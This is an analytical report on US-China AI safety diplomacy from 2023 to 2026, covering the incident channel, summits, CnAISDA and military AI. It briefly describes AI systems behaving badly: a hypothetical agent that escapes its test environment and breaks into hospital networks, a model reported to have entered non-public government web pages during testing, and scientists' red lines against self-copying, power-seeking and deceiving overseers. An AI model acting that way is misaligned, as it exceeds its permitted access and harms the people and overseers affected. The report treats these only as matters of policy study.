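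Trump agreed to the new talks in May, and they took four months to arrange. Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted them because it feared losing its lead, especially after so many countries joined China's AI partnerships in Shanghai in July (Asia Times, 2026). Trump's agreement came before those partnerships, which counts against this explanation. The Americans had a more specific aim, to discuss cooperation in monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks (Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026)).

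Bessent and He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September for the eighth round of their trade consultations. They discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). Bessent called the meeting "very successful" (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026).

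Xi arrived in Washington three days later. At the White House he urged that AI remain under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump said he was reluctant to add them because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Their positions still overlapped, since both had rejected recent calls from people in the American technology industry to slow AI development, according to an Al Jazeera report in ChinaTechNews' *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026).

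The visit seemed at first to have ended without any formal agreement on AI. The White House then published its list of results late on Friday 25 September, and China published its own the next day.

### Two versions of one agreement

The White House published the American version as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China issued a list of eight results, the seventh of which was AI, and its state broadcaster published the list as *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026).

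| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | China–US Artificial Intelligence Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agreed to establish" it |
| Subject | "Risks and benefits related to SI" | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI incidents |
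| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

The versions match so closely that officials probably negotiated the wording together. Both cover AI's benefits as well as its risks, as China had wanted in Geneva. Neither specifies how often the dialogue will meet, who will lead it or whether it must produce anything.

The clearest disagreement is over the name. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term "super intelligence". When asked about it on 26 September, China's Foreign Ministry politely avoided adopting the term, saying that it took the American position seriously and respected the American wording (*外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026)). The difference could cause confusion, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than people. An official who understood the word that way might think the incident channel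 did not cover today's models. Bessent clearly thinks it does, since he has spoken of incidents involving either country's existing models.

Both governments also reassured their own supporters that they had conceded little. Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026)). The journalist who asked Guo Jiakun in September whether a dialogue between two countries was enough also suggested that the new mechanism looked more American than Chinese. The journalist said that China had long wanted broad cooperation that covered ethics and human control, whereas the United States preferred a limited arrangement about safety and warnings, and asked whether China was changing its position. Guo talked about the UN and talks with Washington but did not answer that question (Sputnik's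 *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026)). The journalist had a point, because the agreement includes nothing on open source, aid to developing countries or the UN.

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the summit as producing no major breakthroughs. But Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the AP that the emphasis on working-level contacts could make relations more durable by making them less dependent on the two leaders' friendship. For AI, this would require lower-level officials to meet.

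### Did the November round take place?

It is unclear whether the round planned for November took place. On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to a Reuters report reprinted in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary had included neither subject. A week later the governments had still not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

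Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. English-language reports of the summit mention no separate AI session, heads of delegation or document from the dialogue. Officials may have met without announcing it, or postponed the round. The governments may also have counted the leaders' conversation as the round, since Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue.

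Bessent afterwards described only one AI result, an understanding that people should always be involved in major military decisions. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) makes a larger claim, but BigGo is a news aggregator and its report does not list the guardrails. It also mentions that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence without defining it.

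The new Board of Trade, which Trump and Xi set up to negotiate tariff cuts, has moved faster than the AI dialogue. China's Commerce Ministry announced that the board had held its first meeting by video on 13 November and would soon convene a group on agriculture (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls and that early successes there could build trust. If he is right, slow progress on AI does not prove bad faith. But the AI dialogue may not have held its second round, so it is not yet regular.

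### What an incident channel needs

An incident channel lets one government quickly tell another that something has gone wrong, so that the other does not mistake an accident for an attack. Besides setting up a telephone line, which is the easy part, the governments have to decide in advance which events to report, who makes and takes the call, how soon to call, and what each side does next.

China and the United States have already agreed to warn other countries about nuclear accidents. Both belong to a 1986 convention, drafted after the Chernobyl disaster, that requires a government to give notice "forthwith" if an accident could spread significant radiation across a border. The government must report the time, place and nature of the accident, and each member must name an office that can receive a warning at any hour. The convention can't ensure that governments report honestly, but its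 requirements are fairly clear.

The AI channel has none of these details yet, at least in public.

| Question | What officials have said | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | Before the summit, the US proposed incidents that threaten national security; Bessent later spoke of "serious" ones | Any threshold, or an agreed list of examples |
| Who calls? | Either government may | The offices and people responsible |
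| How fast? | Promptly, according to Bessent | A deadline |
| What does the caller report? | Nothing specific | Whether the caller must identify the model, the developer or the cause |
| What follows? | Nothing | Any duty to stop the system, share evidence or hold back from retaliation |

In a hypothetical case, a Chinese company is testing an unreleased AI agent on a Saturday night when the agent gets out of its test environment and breaks into computers that several American hospitals share. The company's engineers notice two hours later and shut it down, but by then the hospitals have lost access to patient records.

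The engineers would first have to decide whether to tell their own government. They might regard the episode as an ordinary security breach, since nobody has defined an AI incident. If they did report it, they could go to the internet regulator, the industry ministry or the police, and whoever received the report would need to know which office was responsible for contacting Washington. He Lifeng's trade negotiators are unlikely to be on duty overnight.

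Chinese leaders would then have reasons to delay warning Washington. A warning would reveal that a Chinese company had a powerful model the Americans might not know about, and could lead to sanctions or lawsuits. An American government would also be tempted to wait if one of its own companies had caused the damage. But waiting would be dangerous, because American investigators would meanwhile have traced the break-in to servers in China.

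A prompt call would help only if the Americans believed it. Bessent says that attackers already use "dangerous" Chinese models, so some of his colleagues might think the call was a cover story. The Chinese could support their account with the agent's activity records, but the company would probably consider these secret. The governments have not announced a procedure for sharing such evidence.

EconoTimes reports that Christopher LaRoche made a similar argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He pointed to the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War, and warned that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one side could misread a technical failure as an attack. In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments should get used to regular contact before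 a crisis. An easy first step in line with their advice would be for officials to rehearse hypothetical cases like this one and find out where they disagree.

A direct line between Washington and Beijing can also leave out the country affected by an AI incident, as a recent case in Australia shows. OpenAI said that in June 2026, during internal training and testing, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health insurance statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Whether the incident counts as serious or minor depends on the definition used.

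### The dispute over copying

On 8 September 2026, twelve days before the New York talks, three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba were among the six.

Distillation means training one model to imitate another's answers. A developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the replies. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Chinese companies are accused of doing it to competitors' models without permission. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

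Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July, according to Reuters. They are right that it is common, and it is not in itself illegal, but this does not excuse the alleged deception. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models, and a company that opens thousands of accounts under false names presumably knows it is breaking the rules.

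The two sides also disagree about how much Chinese companies gained from distillation. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view seems more likely, because a company also needs skilled engineers and a lot of computing power to turn millions of answers into a good model. DeepSeek and others have also published training methods that foreign researchers found useful. Still, distillation could save a company much of the cost of discovering how to produce good answers.

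The dispute makes safety cooperation harder. Bessent wants the two countries to compare how they test models before release. A detailed account of a test can reveal what a model can do and how its developer found out, and an American company that thinks a competitor has been copying it will not want to help that competitor further. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests starting with technical information that isn't sensitive, though EconoTimes reports that he also expects distrust to slow progress. Methods for investigating accidents might be a good place to start, since they are useful to both sides and reveal little about how to build a better model.

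### Is China trading safety for chips?

Some American critics suspect that China takes part in safety talks to get chip controls eased. The two subjects do seem connected. China protested against the controls in Geneva, and in 2026 it put its trade negotiators in charge of the AI talks. Al Jazeera reported that, after Xi's Washington visit, the two governments planned to continue discussing both AI and licences for technology transfer.

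Chinese commentators openly link cooperation on AI risk to trade restrictions. *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary on the new dialogue from the state-run site China Economic Net, welcomes the chance to assess risks together and reduce misunderstandings. It also argues that "technology and trade barriers" raise the cost of innovation and leave less room for cooperation. The position is coherent, since China can reasonably ask why it should trust a partner on safety that is trying to hold back its industry. It also serves China's interests, because removing the barriers would mean the United States selling it more chips.

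Trading chips for safety talks would be a bad deal for the United States. China could use the chips for years, but either government could suspend the talks in a day. Some supporters of the export controls also see them as a safety measure, because they slow a rival and give the leading country more time to make its systems safe. In their view, selling chips to get talks would defeat the purpose of the talks. China would reply that the controls are dangerous because they make both countries hurry.

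So far, the public record does not show such an exchange. China agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel although the United States had announced no easing of the controls. When the Commerce Department tightened them just before the Shenzhen summit, China went ahead with the meeting, and Xi raised human control of AI there. China has ordered few H200s, which suggests that Beijing would not place much value on access to second-tier chips as a concession. It might bargain harder for Nvidia's best chips or for the machines China needs to make its own.

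American policy has also been divided. Bessent leads the AI talks, but the Commerce Department writes the chip rules. After the Shenzhen summit, he played down differences he had earlier described between his department and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (AsiaOne). Bessent said the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition" between the countries, which suggests that he wants to keep AI safety separate from the rivalry with China, even though he is responsible for both.

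### What the talks are worth

Former American officials say that safety talks give Washington useful information about China's AI progress, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The claim is plausible but hard to check, because anything valuable that officials learned would probably stay secret. Anyone can already test China's open-weight models, but talks could add information about unreleased models and about how the Chinese government would handle an emergency.

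China would learn about the United States in return. This would harm the United States if American officials revealed technical secrets, but some of the exchange would benefit both countries. If Chinese officials understood how the United States would investigate an AI-driven cyberattack, they would be less likely to expect immediate retaliation and might report an accident sooner.

Chinese scholars also see the talks as a matter of status. Diao Daming of Renmin University in Beijing said in *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (2026), a state radio report, that the two powers were able and obliged to manage "the pace and direction" of AI development. He expected their dialogue to be a "dual engine" for global governance. Managing the pace would go well beyond what Xi and Trump have agreed. Governments that China has promised an equal say, such as those of Laos or Kenya, might also question why two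 powers should lead.

The best argument for continuing the talks is that they require little effort and could matter greatly in an emergency. The main danger is that governments or the public will assume the incident channel works because the leaders announced it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will also have to decide the future of a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027.

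## How does China engage Europe, the AI summits and foreign scientists?

China sent officials to all four global AI summits between 2023 and 2026. Three of the summits fell within the 28 months when China held no official AI talks with the United States. China endorsed the main declarations at Bletchley Park, Paris and New Delhi, but not the more demanding statement in Seoul. None of these texts is legally binding. Chinese scientists have gone further than their government and joined Western colleagues in asking for firm limits on what developers may build. Some of these scientists lead CnAISDA, the network that deals with other countries' AI safety institutes on China's behalf.

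### The four summits

| Summit | China's representative | China's position | What governments undertook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Wu Zhaohui, vice-minister of science and technology | Signed | To identify shared risks, study them and develop policies to reduce them |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Officials at the ministers' meeting | Did not sign | To develop shared thresholds for severe risks |
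| Paris, February 2025 | Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing, as Xi's special representative | Signed | To pursue accessible, trustworthy and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Chen Jiachang, vice-minister of science and technology | Endorsed | Voluntary principles and initiatives |

Singer, Elmgren and Guest's *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes Britain's decision to invite China to Bletchley as controversial. Wu told the opening session that China was willing to talk to all sides about regulation, according to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). The declaration he signed left each government free to choose its own rules. The signatories agreed that developers had a strong responsibility to make their systems safe, including by testing them, but did not ask anyone to hand over a model. *The AI Seoul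 Summit*, by the American think tank CSIS, overstates the declaration when it describes it as calling on developers to submit frontier models for safety testing.

China took part only in the first day's meetings. The hosts did not include it on the second day, when a smaller group of governments agreed with leading companies to test new models before release. China could therefore sign the general declaration but had no part in the testing agreement.

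In Seoul, too, the hosts did not invite China to the leaders' meeting, a video call on 21 May 2024 in which ten countries and the EU agreed on a declaration. Chinese officials could attend the ministers' meeting the next day, and the UK government's list of participants, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), includes China and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. At that meeting, 27 countries and the EU promised to develop shared thresholds for severe risks. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a threshold would mark the point at which a model became too dangerous without extra safeguards, for example because it could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon.

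China did not sign, and gave no prominent explanation. It cannot have been following the developing countries, because "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda among the signatories. China may have disliked the thresholds, because once a government agrees that some models are too dangerous to release as they are, others can ask about its own companies' models. It may also have been unwilling to join an agenda that other leaders had set without it the day before. China missed little by not signing, because the governments did not agree on any thresholds in Paris.

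France gave safety a smaller place at its summit. Its officials had told CSIS beforehand that safety would be just one of five topics. The Asia Business Daily's *At AI Summit, Korea Raises Low-Power Technology Issue* reports that about 60 countries, including China, adopted the final declaration, while the United States and Britain refused. Britain said the text lacked practical detail on global governance and dealt too little with national security.

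China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* contrasts the American withdrawal with the launch of CnAISDA in Paris the same week. China looked more cooperative than the two countries that had created the first AI safety institutes. But the declaration was mainly about access to AI, jobs and the environment, so China could easily support it, and its signature is poor evidence of concern about catastrophic risk.

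According to I-AIIG (2026), an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, Chen Jiachang presented Xi's 2023 initiative in New Delhi and promised to help carry out the UN resolution on capacity-building. He mentioned risks only in general terms. One attendee thought Chinese participation was "almost nonexistent", which *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* attributes to the Chinese New Year holiday. That description may be fair for companies, but China also sent diplomats and experts, and Liang Zheng of I-AIIG had helped prepare the summit's documents.

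The United States and China were among the 86 countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that many participants wanted to keep a handful of American and Chinese companies from taking most of AI's benefits. This was awkward for China, which presents itself as a fellow developing country but was seen by these participants as one of the powers to balance.

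### Company pledges and the scientific report

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 that made safety commitments in Seoul, as South China Morning Post's *China's Zhipu AI joins 15 tech firms including Google, Microsoft* (2024) reported. Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would measure them. It also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below an intolerable level. Two more Chinese developers, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed around the time of the Paris summit.

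These pledges are stricter than anything the Chinese government signed, but only the companies themselves enforce them. By December 2025 METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, had counted twelve companies with published frameworks, none of them Chinese. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not join the Seoul commitments, though they signed a Chinese version.

Chinese scientists also helped to write the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the Bletchley summit and summarises research on what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, led the work, and the first full edition appeared in January 2025. Zeng Yi sat on its international expert panel. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua, were senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, was one of the writers. The report does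 not recommend policies, so Chinese experts could help describe the risks without committing their government to a particular response.

### France, the EU and Britain

Xi and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, issued a joint declaration on AI and global governance on 6 May 2024, during Xi's state visit to Paris. They acknowledged AI's risks and benefits, supported a role for the UN and agreed to attend each other's AI conferences. China kept its promise the next year by sending a vice-premier to Paris, a more senior official than it sent to Bletchley or New Delhi. The two presidents did not agree to test models together or report incidents to each other.

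China's official exchanges with the EU have produced less. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, discussed AI among other digital subjects with Zhang Guoqing in Beijing in September 2023. The EU–China summit of July 2025 ended with a joint statement on climate but none on AI. Chinese developers mostly deal with Europe as a regulator. The EU's AI Act applies to them if they offer models there, and in January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. No Chinese company was among the first to sign the EU's voluntary code to help developers comply with the act.

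Relations with Britain improved in early 2026, when Prime Minister Keir Starmer visited Beijing. Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, held his first call with Xi in September. An agency summary on ChinaTechNews, *Xi and Burnham* (2026), mentions cooperation on technology and finance but not AI safety.

Two months later the governments argued over AI and hacking. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre predicted it was "highly likely" that China would routinely use AI in hacking operations by 2028. On 4 November the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that Britain had no evidence and was using the accusation as a pretext to hold back Chinese AI, according to Xinhua's *China expresses grave concern over speculative accusation brought by UK* (2026). She called for new UN rules on AI and cybersecurity. Global Times' *China expresses 'serious concern' over UK's unfounded 'cyber challenge'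 claims* (2026) also quotes her warning that such accusations would damage Britain's credibility "in global cooperation on AI safety governance". The dispute gave China grounds to question Britain's suitability as a mediator at the time Burnham was preparing to take on that role.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham had been offering Britain as an "honest broker" for a global AI agreement since September, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 group of large economies will adopt while Britain chairs it in 2027. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office gives four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent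 experts should check that developers are managing the risks. AI should serve purposes such as medicine and be kept from "bad actors".

China does not seem to have responded publicly by early December. It could easily accept the first aim, since Xi has used almost the same words about human control. Incident reporting would fit his call for early warning, although China has not said what it would disclose. The independent checks would be the hardest to accept. Chinese regulators might be willing to let a Chinese institute examine a company's unreleased model, but they would be less willing to let a British or American evaluator do so, especially after the row over hacking.

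In September the Foreign Ministry's Guo Jiakun had responded to American technology leaders' calls to slow AI down by saying that he wanted safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", but that no country or company could find the solution alone (Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026)). He didn't endorse a slowdown. China would probably give Burnham a similar answer, supporting the aim but asking why the G20 should lead instead of the UN.

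The G20 suits China better than the leaders' sessions at the first two summits did, because China is a full member and the group works by consensus. But Burnham hopes to unite rich countries around common standards, according to the Greek news site Enikos's summary of *Politico*'s reporting. If he settles the details with them first, China could object that it was again being asked to accept other countries' rules.

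The United States may be the bigger obstacle. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that in September all G20 members, including China, backed American-led principles on AI. These favour relying on existing regulators, and prefer rules against demonstrated harms to rules against hypothetical ones. Burnham worries most about AI that improves itself without human direction, and he wants rules before it causes harm. He would therefore have to persuade the G20 to move away from a position it adopted only three months ago.

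### CnAISDA

CnAISDA first appeared in public in February 2025, at an official side event of the Paris summit. MIRI's July 2026 memo dates CnAISDA's founding to June 2025, possibly because Singer and colleagues published their study of the network that month. That study describes the Paris launch and reprints a document from it, so February is the better date.

Chinese scientists began to want an AI safety institute of their own after Britain and the United States announced theirs at Bletchley. Several groups competed for the role during 2024. Some set up institutes in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese AI safety institute. The government avoided choosing among them by forming a network.

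The members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry. One of the two, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, already tests AI models. The other, the China Center for Information Industry Development, is a surprising choice because it mainly serves industry and has done little on AI safety. Singer and colleagues think it may provide administrative support or represent industry's interest in growth.

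Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng are the best-known figures. Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, has given some of the starkest warnings. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai he compared advanced AI to a new species and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". The government backed the conference, so Chinese scientists can evidently discuss human extinction in public. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, does not appear on CnAISDA's website but has promoted the association in Paris and in the Hong Kong press.

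In mid-2025 Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff, research team or budget for CnAISDA, while Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 employees. CnAISDA used Tsinghua's address and telephone number, and its website was only in English. Fu said that the network had government support but did not name the ministry. Singer and colleagues suggest it is the National Development and Reform Commission. CnAISDA can receive foreign visitors and bring the right Chinese experts to a meeting, and some of its members test models themselves. But there is no evidence that it can order a Chinese company to hand over a model for testing.

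CnAISDA's name puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. In the English version of the document from the Paris launch, CnAISDA proposes to "set early warning thresholds" for AI that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version calls for early warning (预警) of such systems but doesn't mention thresholds. This may be loose translation, but China had declined to support thresholds in Seoul.

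In both versions, CnAISDA also wants the world to be able to stop the distribution of dangerous models. That goal is hard to reconcile with China's enthusiasm for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. In an article at the time of the launch, Fu accepted that open models are easier to misuse, but argued against Bengio that more people can inspect them and find their faults. Her argument works better for ordinary faults than for a model that could help someone make a weapon, because one malicious user is enough to cause the harm.

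CnAISDA calls itself a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, but it doesn't appear to have joined their international network. Ten countries and the EU agreed in Seoul to form the network, which began work in San Francisco in November 2024 without China. The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, according to China Focus.

American policy makes contact harder. The United States has restricted American exports to BAAI by putting it on the Entity List, and an American institute would have to consider this before starting a joint project. Other countries are freer to cooperate. Britain's institute has approached Chinese organisations, and Singapore has worked with BAAI on testing AI systems for weaknesses. CnAISDA's first practical partners, if it gains any, are therefore likely to come from outside the United States.

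### Scientists' dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the most prominent unofficial talks on catastrophic risk. Yao and Bengio are among the scientists who convene them. The first took place near Oxford in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, and later ones in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Siddiqui, whose paper recommends more US-China dialogue, works for the Safe AI Forum, the non-profit that runs the meetings, so he has an interest in the talks' success.

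At the Beijing meeting in March 2024 the Chinese and Western participants agreed on five red lines. No AI system should be able to:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- give substantial help in designing weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

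The statement asked governments to register AI models and training runs above a certain size or capability, and asked developers to prove that their models would stay within the red lines. A company planning a powerful new agent would have to register before training it, and show by tests or mathematical proof that the agent could not, for example, copy itself to another computer. If the company's government did not enforce these rules, an international audit could lead other countries to close their markets to the company's models.

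No government has adopted the whole scheme. The audit would be especially hard for China to accept, because foreigners would judge Chinese regulation. The Trump administration, which rejects global governance of AI, would dislike it too. The first red line has become more urgent since 2024, as Burnham's warning about self-improving AI suggests.

Concordia AI took part in the Seoul summit and does less visible work between such meetings. It publishes English-language accounts of Chinese safety policy and interviews Chinese experts about their views. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) notes that Concordia also worked with the Shanghai AI Laboratory on a framework under which the laboratory should test models for extreme risks before releasing them. Foreign researchers rely on Concordia a good deal. Siddiqui and colleagues, for example, used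 one of its reports to find Chinese government documents for their comparison of Chinese and American policy.

A study of 44 documents from Chinese and American governments and companies found at least moderate agreement about every major category of risk except privacy. It left out international declarations to focus on what each side tells its own people. This makes the result more convincing than a comparison of summit speeches, although the documents were collected in April 2024, before Trump changed American policy.

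Other channels bring in security experts. Fu's centre at Tsinghua has long discussed AI and national security with American think tanks, including Brookings. At the New Delhi summit, Wang Jingyu of I-AIIG joined a discussion of frontier AI safety that Brookings helped organise. Wang had travelled with the Chinese delegation. Such overlap lets an unofficial participant report back to officials the same day.

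### From scientists to official texts

The clearest case of influence began with the commitments companies made in Seoul. A Chinese industry alliance that works under the industry ministry's guidance later published its own version, which 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Some members of CnAISDA helped bring the idea to China, according to Singer and colleagues. Many more Chinese companies have signed the domestic version than the original, perhaps because a promise organised at home was easier to accept.

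In a second case, CnAISDA used wording similar to the scientists'. In Beijing in 2024, the scientists wanted governments to have "visibility" into the most advanced AI and the means to stem the "distribution and operation of dangerous models". Eleven months later, CnAISDA proposed that the world keep informed about the most advanced systems and have the means to stop the distribution and operation (分发和运营) of dangerous models. The similarity is too close to be a coincidence, and Yao's part in both bodies could easily explain it. However, CnAISDA is only partly official, and the government has not adopted the sentence as policy.

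Xue may have had an earlier influence on official language about human control. In 2021 he chaired a science ministry advisory committee that published ethical norms for AI, including a requirement that AI always remain under human control. China used nearly the same phrase in its 2023 initiative, and Xi repeated it in Shanghai in 2026. But the committee already belonged to the policy system, so Xue may have been expressing a view that officials shared.

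The evidence on early warning is weaker. In April 2025, two months after CnAISDA's launch, the Party's Politburo held a study session on AI and called for systems for "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". Singer and colleagues take such statements as a sign that the scientists may be shaping the leaders' thinking. The timing fits, but Chinese officials use the same sequence for floods and epidemics, and the 2007 emergency law already included it. The leaders could have applied their usual approach to a new danger without help from CnAISDA.

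In July 2024 Xue led the drafting of a paper by several Chinese institutions that called AI safety a global public good. Chinese leaders now use a similar phrase for AI itself, by which they mostly mean sharing the technology rather than making it safe. They may have borrowed the phrase from the scientists, but China also uses it for many other policies.

The scientists' most demanding proposals have not appeared in official texts. Chinese leaders now speak of early warning and human control, but they have not proposed an international audit or said that countries whose regulation is too weak should lose access to foreign markets.

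### Display or preparation?

Sceptics argue that China uses these forums to look open and responsible without accepting any limits. There is considerable evidence for this. China did not join the one summit statement that called for shared risk thresholds, and CnAISDA, its counterpart to the safety institutes, has no visible budget or power over companies. Singer and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the scientists, also think the government backs CnAISDA mainly because it wants a place in international discussions. Foreigners may mistake Yao's warnings for the Party's views, although he and his colleagues are still a minority in Chinese AI policy.

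Defenders reply that unofficial contacts also came before arms control agreements. American, Soviet and other scientists met at the Pugwash conferences from 1957, and in 1962 some of them proposed sealed, automatic instruments to detect underground nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, took up the idea in letters to President John F. Kennedy. The two governments still could not agree on how many inspections to allow, so their 1963 treaty banned all nuclear tests except those underground.

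China has its own precedent for such talks between scientists. Its nuclear weapons scientists began regular meetings with a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences in 1988, and China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. The meetings helped train Chinese experts in arms control. China had other reasons to sign too, because the other nuclear powers were signing and it had just finished a series of tests.

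The scientists' task is harder with AI than it was with nuclear testing. Private companies build most frontier models, whereas governments owned the bombs. A training run in a data centre is also much harder to detect from abroad than a large nuclear explosion. Chinese nuclear scientists worked directly on the state's weapons, while Yao and his colleagues do not control what DeepSeek or Alibaba releases.

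Scientists can still make some progress before governments are ready to negotiate. In *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, Ebner, Jamal and colleagues surveyed and interviewed experts and concluded that informal diplomacy can prepare the way for binding rules but cannot replace them. The experts trusted researchers more than companies but thought researchers had too little power to shape the results. Ebner and colleagues expect early progress to be easiest on incident reporting and shared definitions of risk, because neither requires anyone to reveal how a model works.

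The incident channel between Washington and Beijing needs a definition of a reportable incident. GCSP's article suggests one that would cover the theft of a model's weights, harmful cyberattacks by an AI acting alone and serious loss of control, with about 72 hours to report them. A group like the International Dialogues could work out the details and test them on hypothetical cases, and the two governments could then decide whether to use the result.

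## What has China accepted and refused on military AI?

China has accepted general statements that people should control weapons, including one with the United States about nuclear weapons. It has usually avoided endorsing more specific texts, even when they were not binding. The United States supported most of those texts until 2024, but under Trump it has come to oppose new rules more openly than China does.

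### The nuclear statement

Xi and Biden met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. They affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's account of the meeting included the statement on nuclear weapons.

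Biden's adviser Jake Sullivan said the United States and China had never before made this statement about human control of nuclear weapons (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). He did not think either country was about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons. He called human control "a good place to start" for two nuclear powers that lead in AI (Free Malaysia Today, *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons*, 2024).

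The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to match it. China probably had little objection to the idea itself, but it avoids nuclear negotiations with the United States, whose arsenal is several times larger. In July 2024 it suspended arms control talks to protest American weapons sales to Taiwan. The Lima statement let the leaders agree on this one issue without returning to other nuclear questions.

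The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It doesn't cover the earlier steps, when sensors look for incoming missiles, analysts judge whether an attack is real, and officers prepare options. American policy covers more of the process. According to *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024), the Biden administration said in October 2024 that a human should stay "in the loop" both for informing and for executing nuclear decisions. Under the Lima wording, an AI system could produce the warning that missiles were on their way. A president would still make the decision, but with only a few minutes and no other source of information, might trust the warning without question.

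Xi and Biden also left "control" undefined and set up no way to check that either country was keeping its word. They did not mention conventional weapons that use AI to find and attack the other side's nuclear forces.

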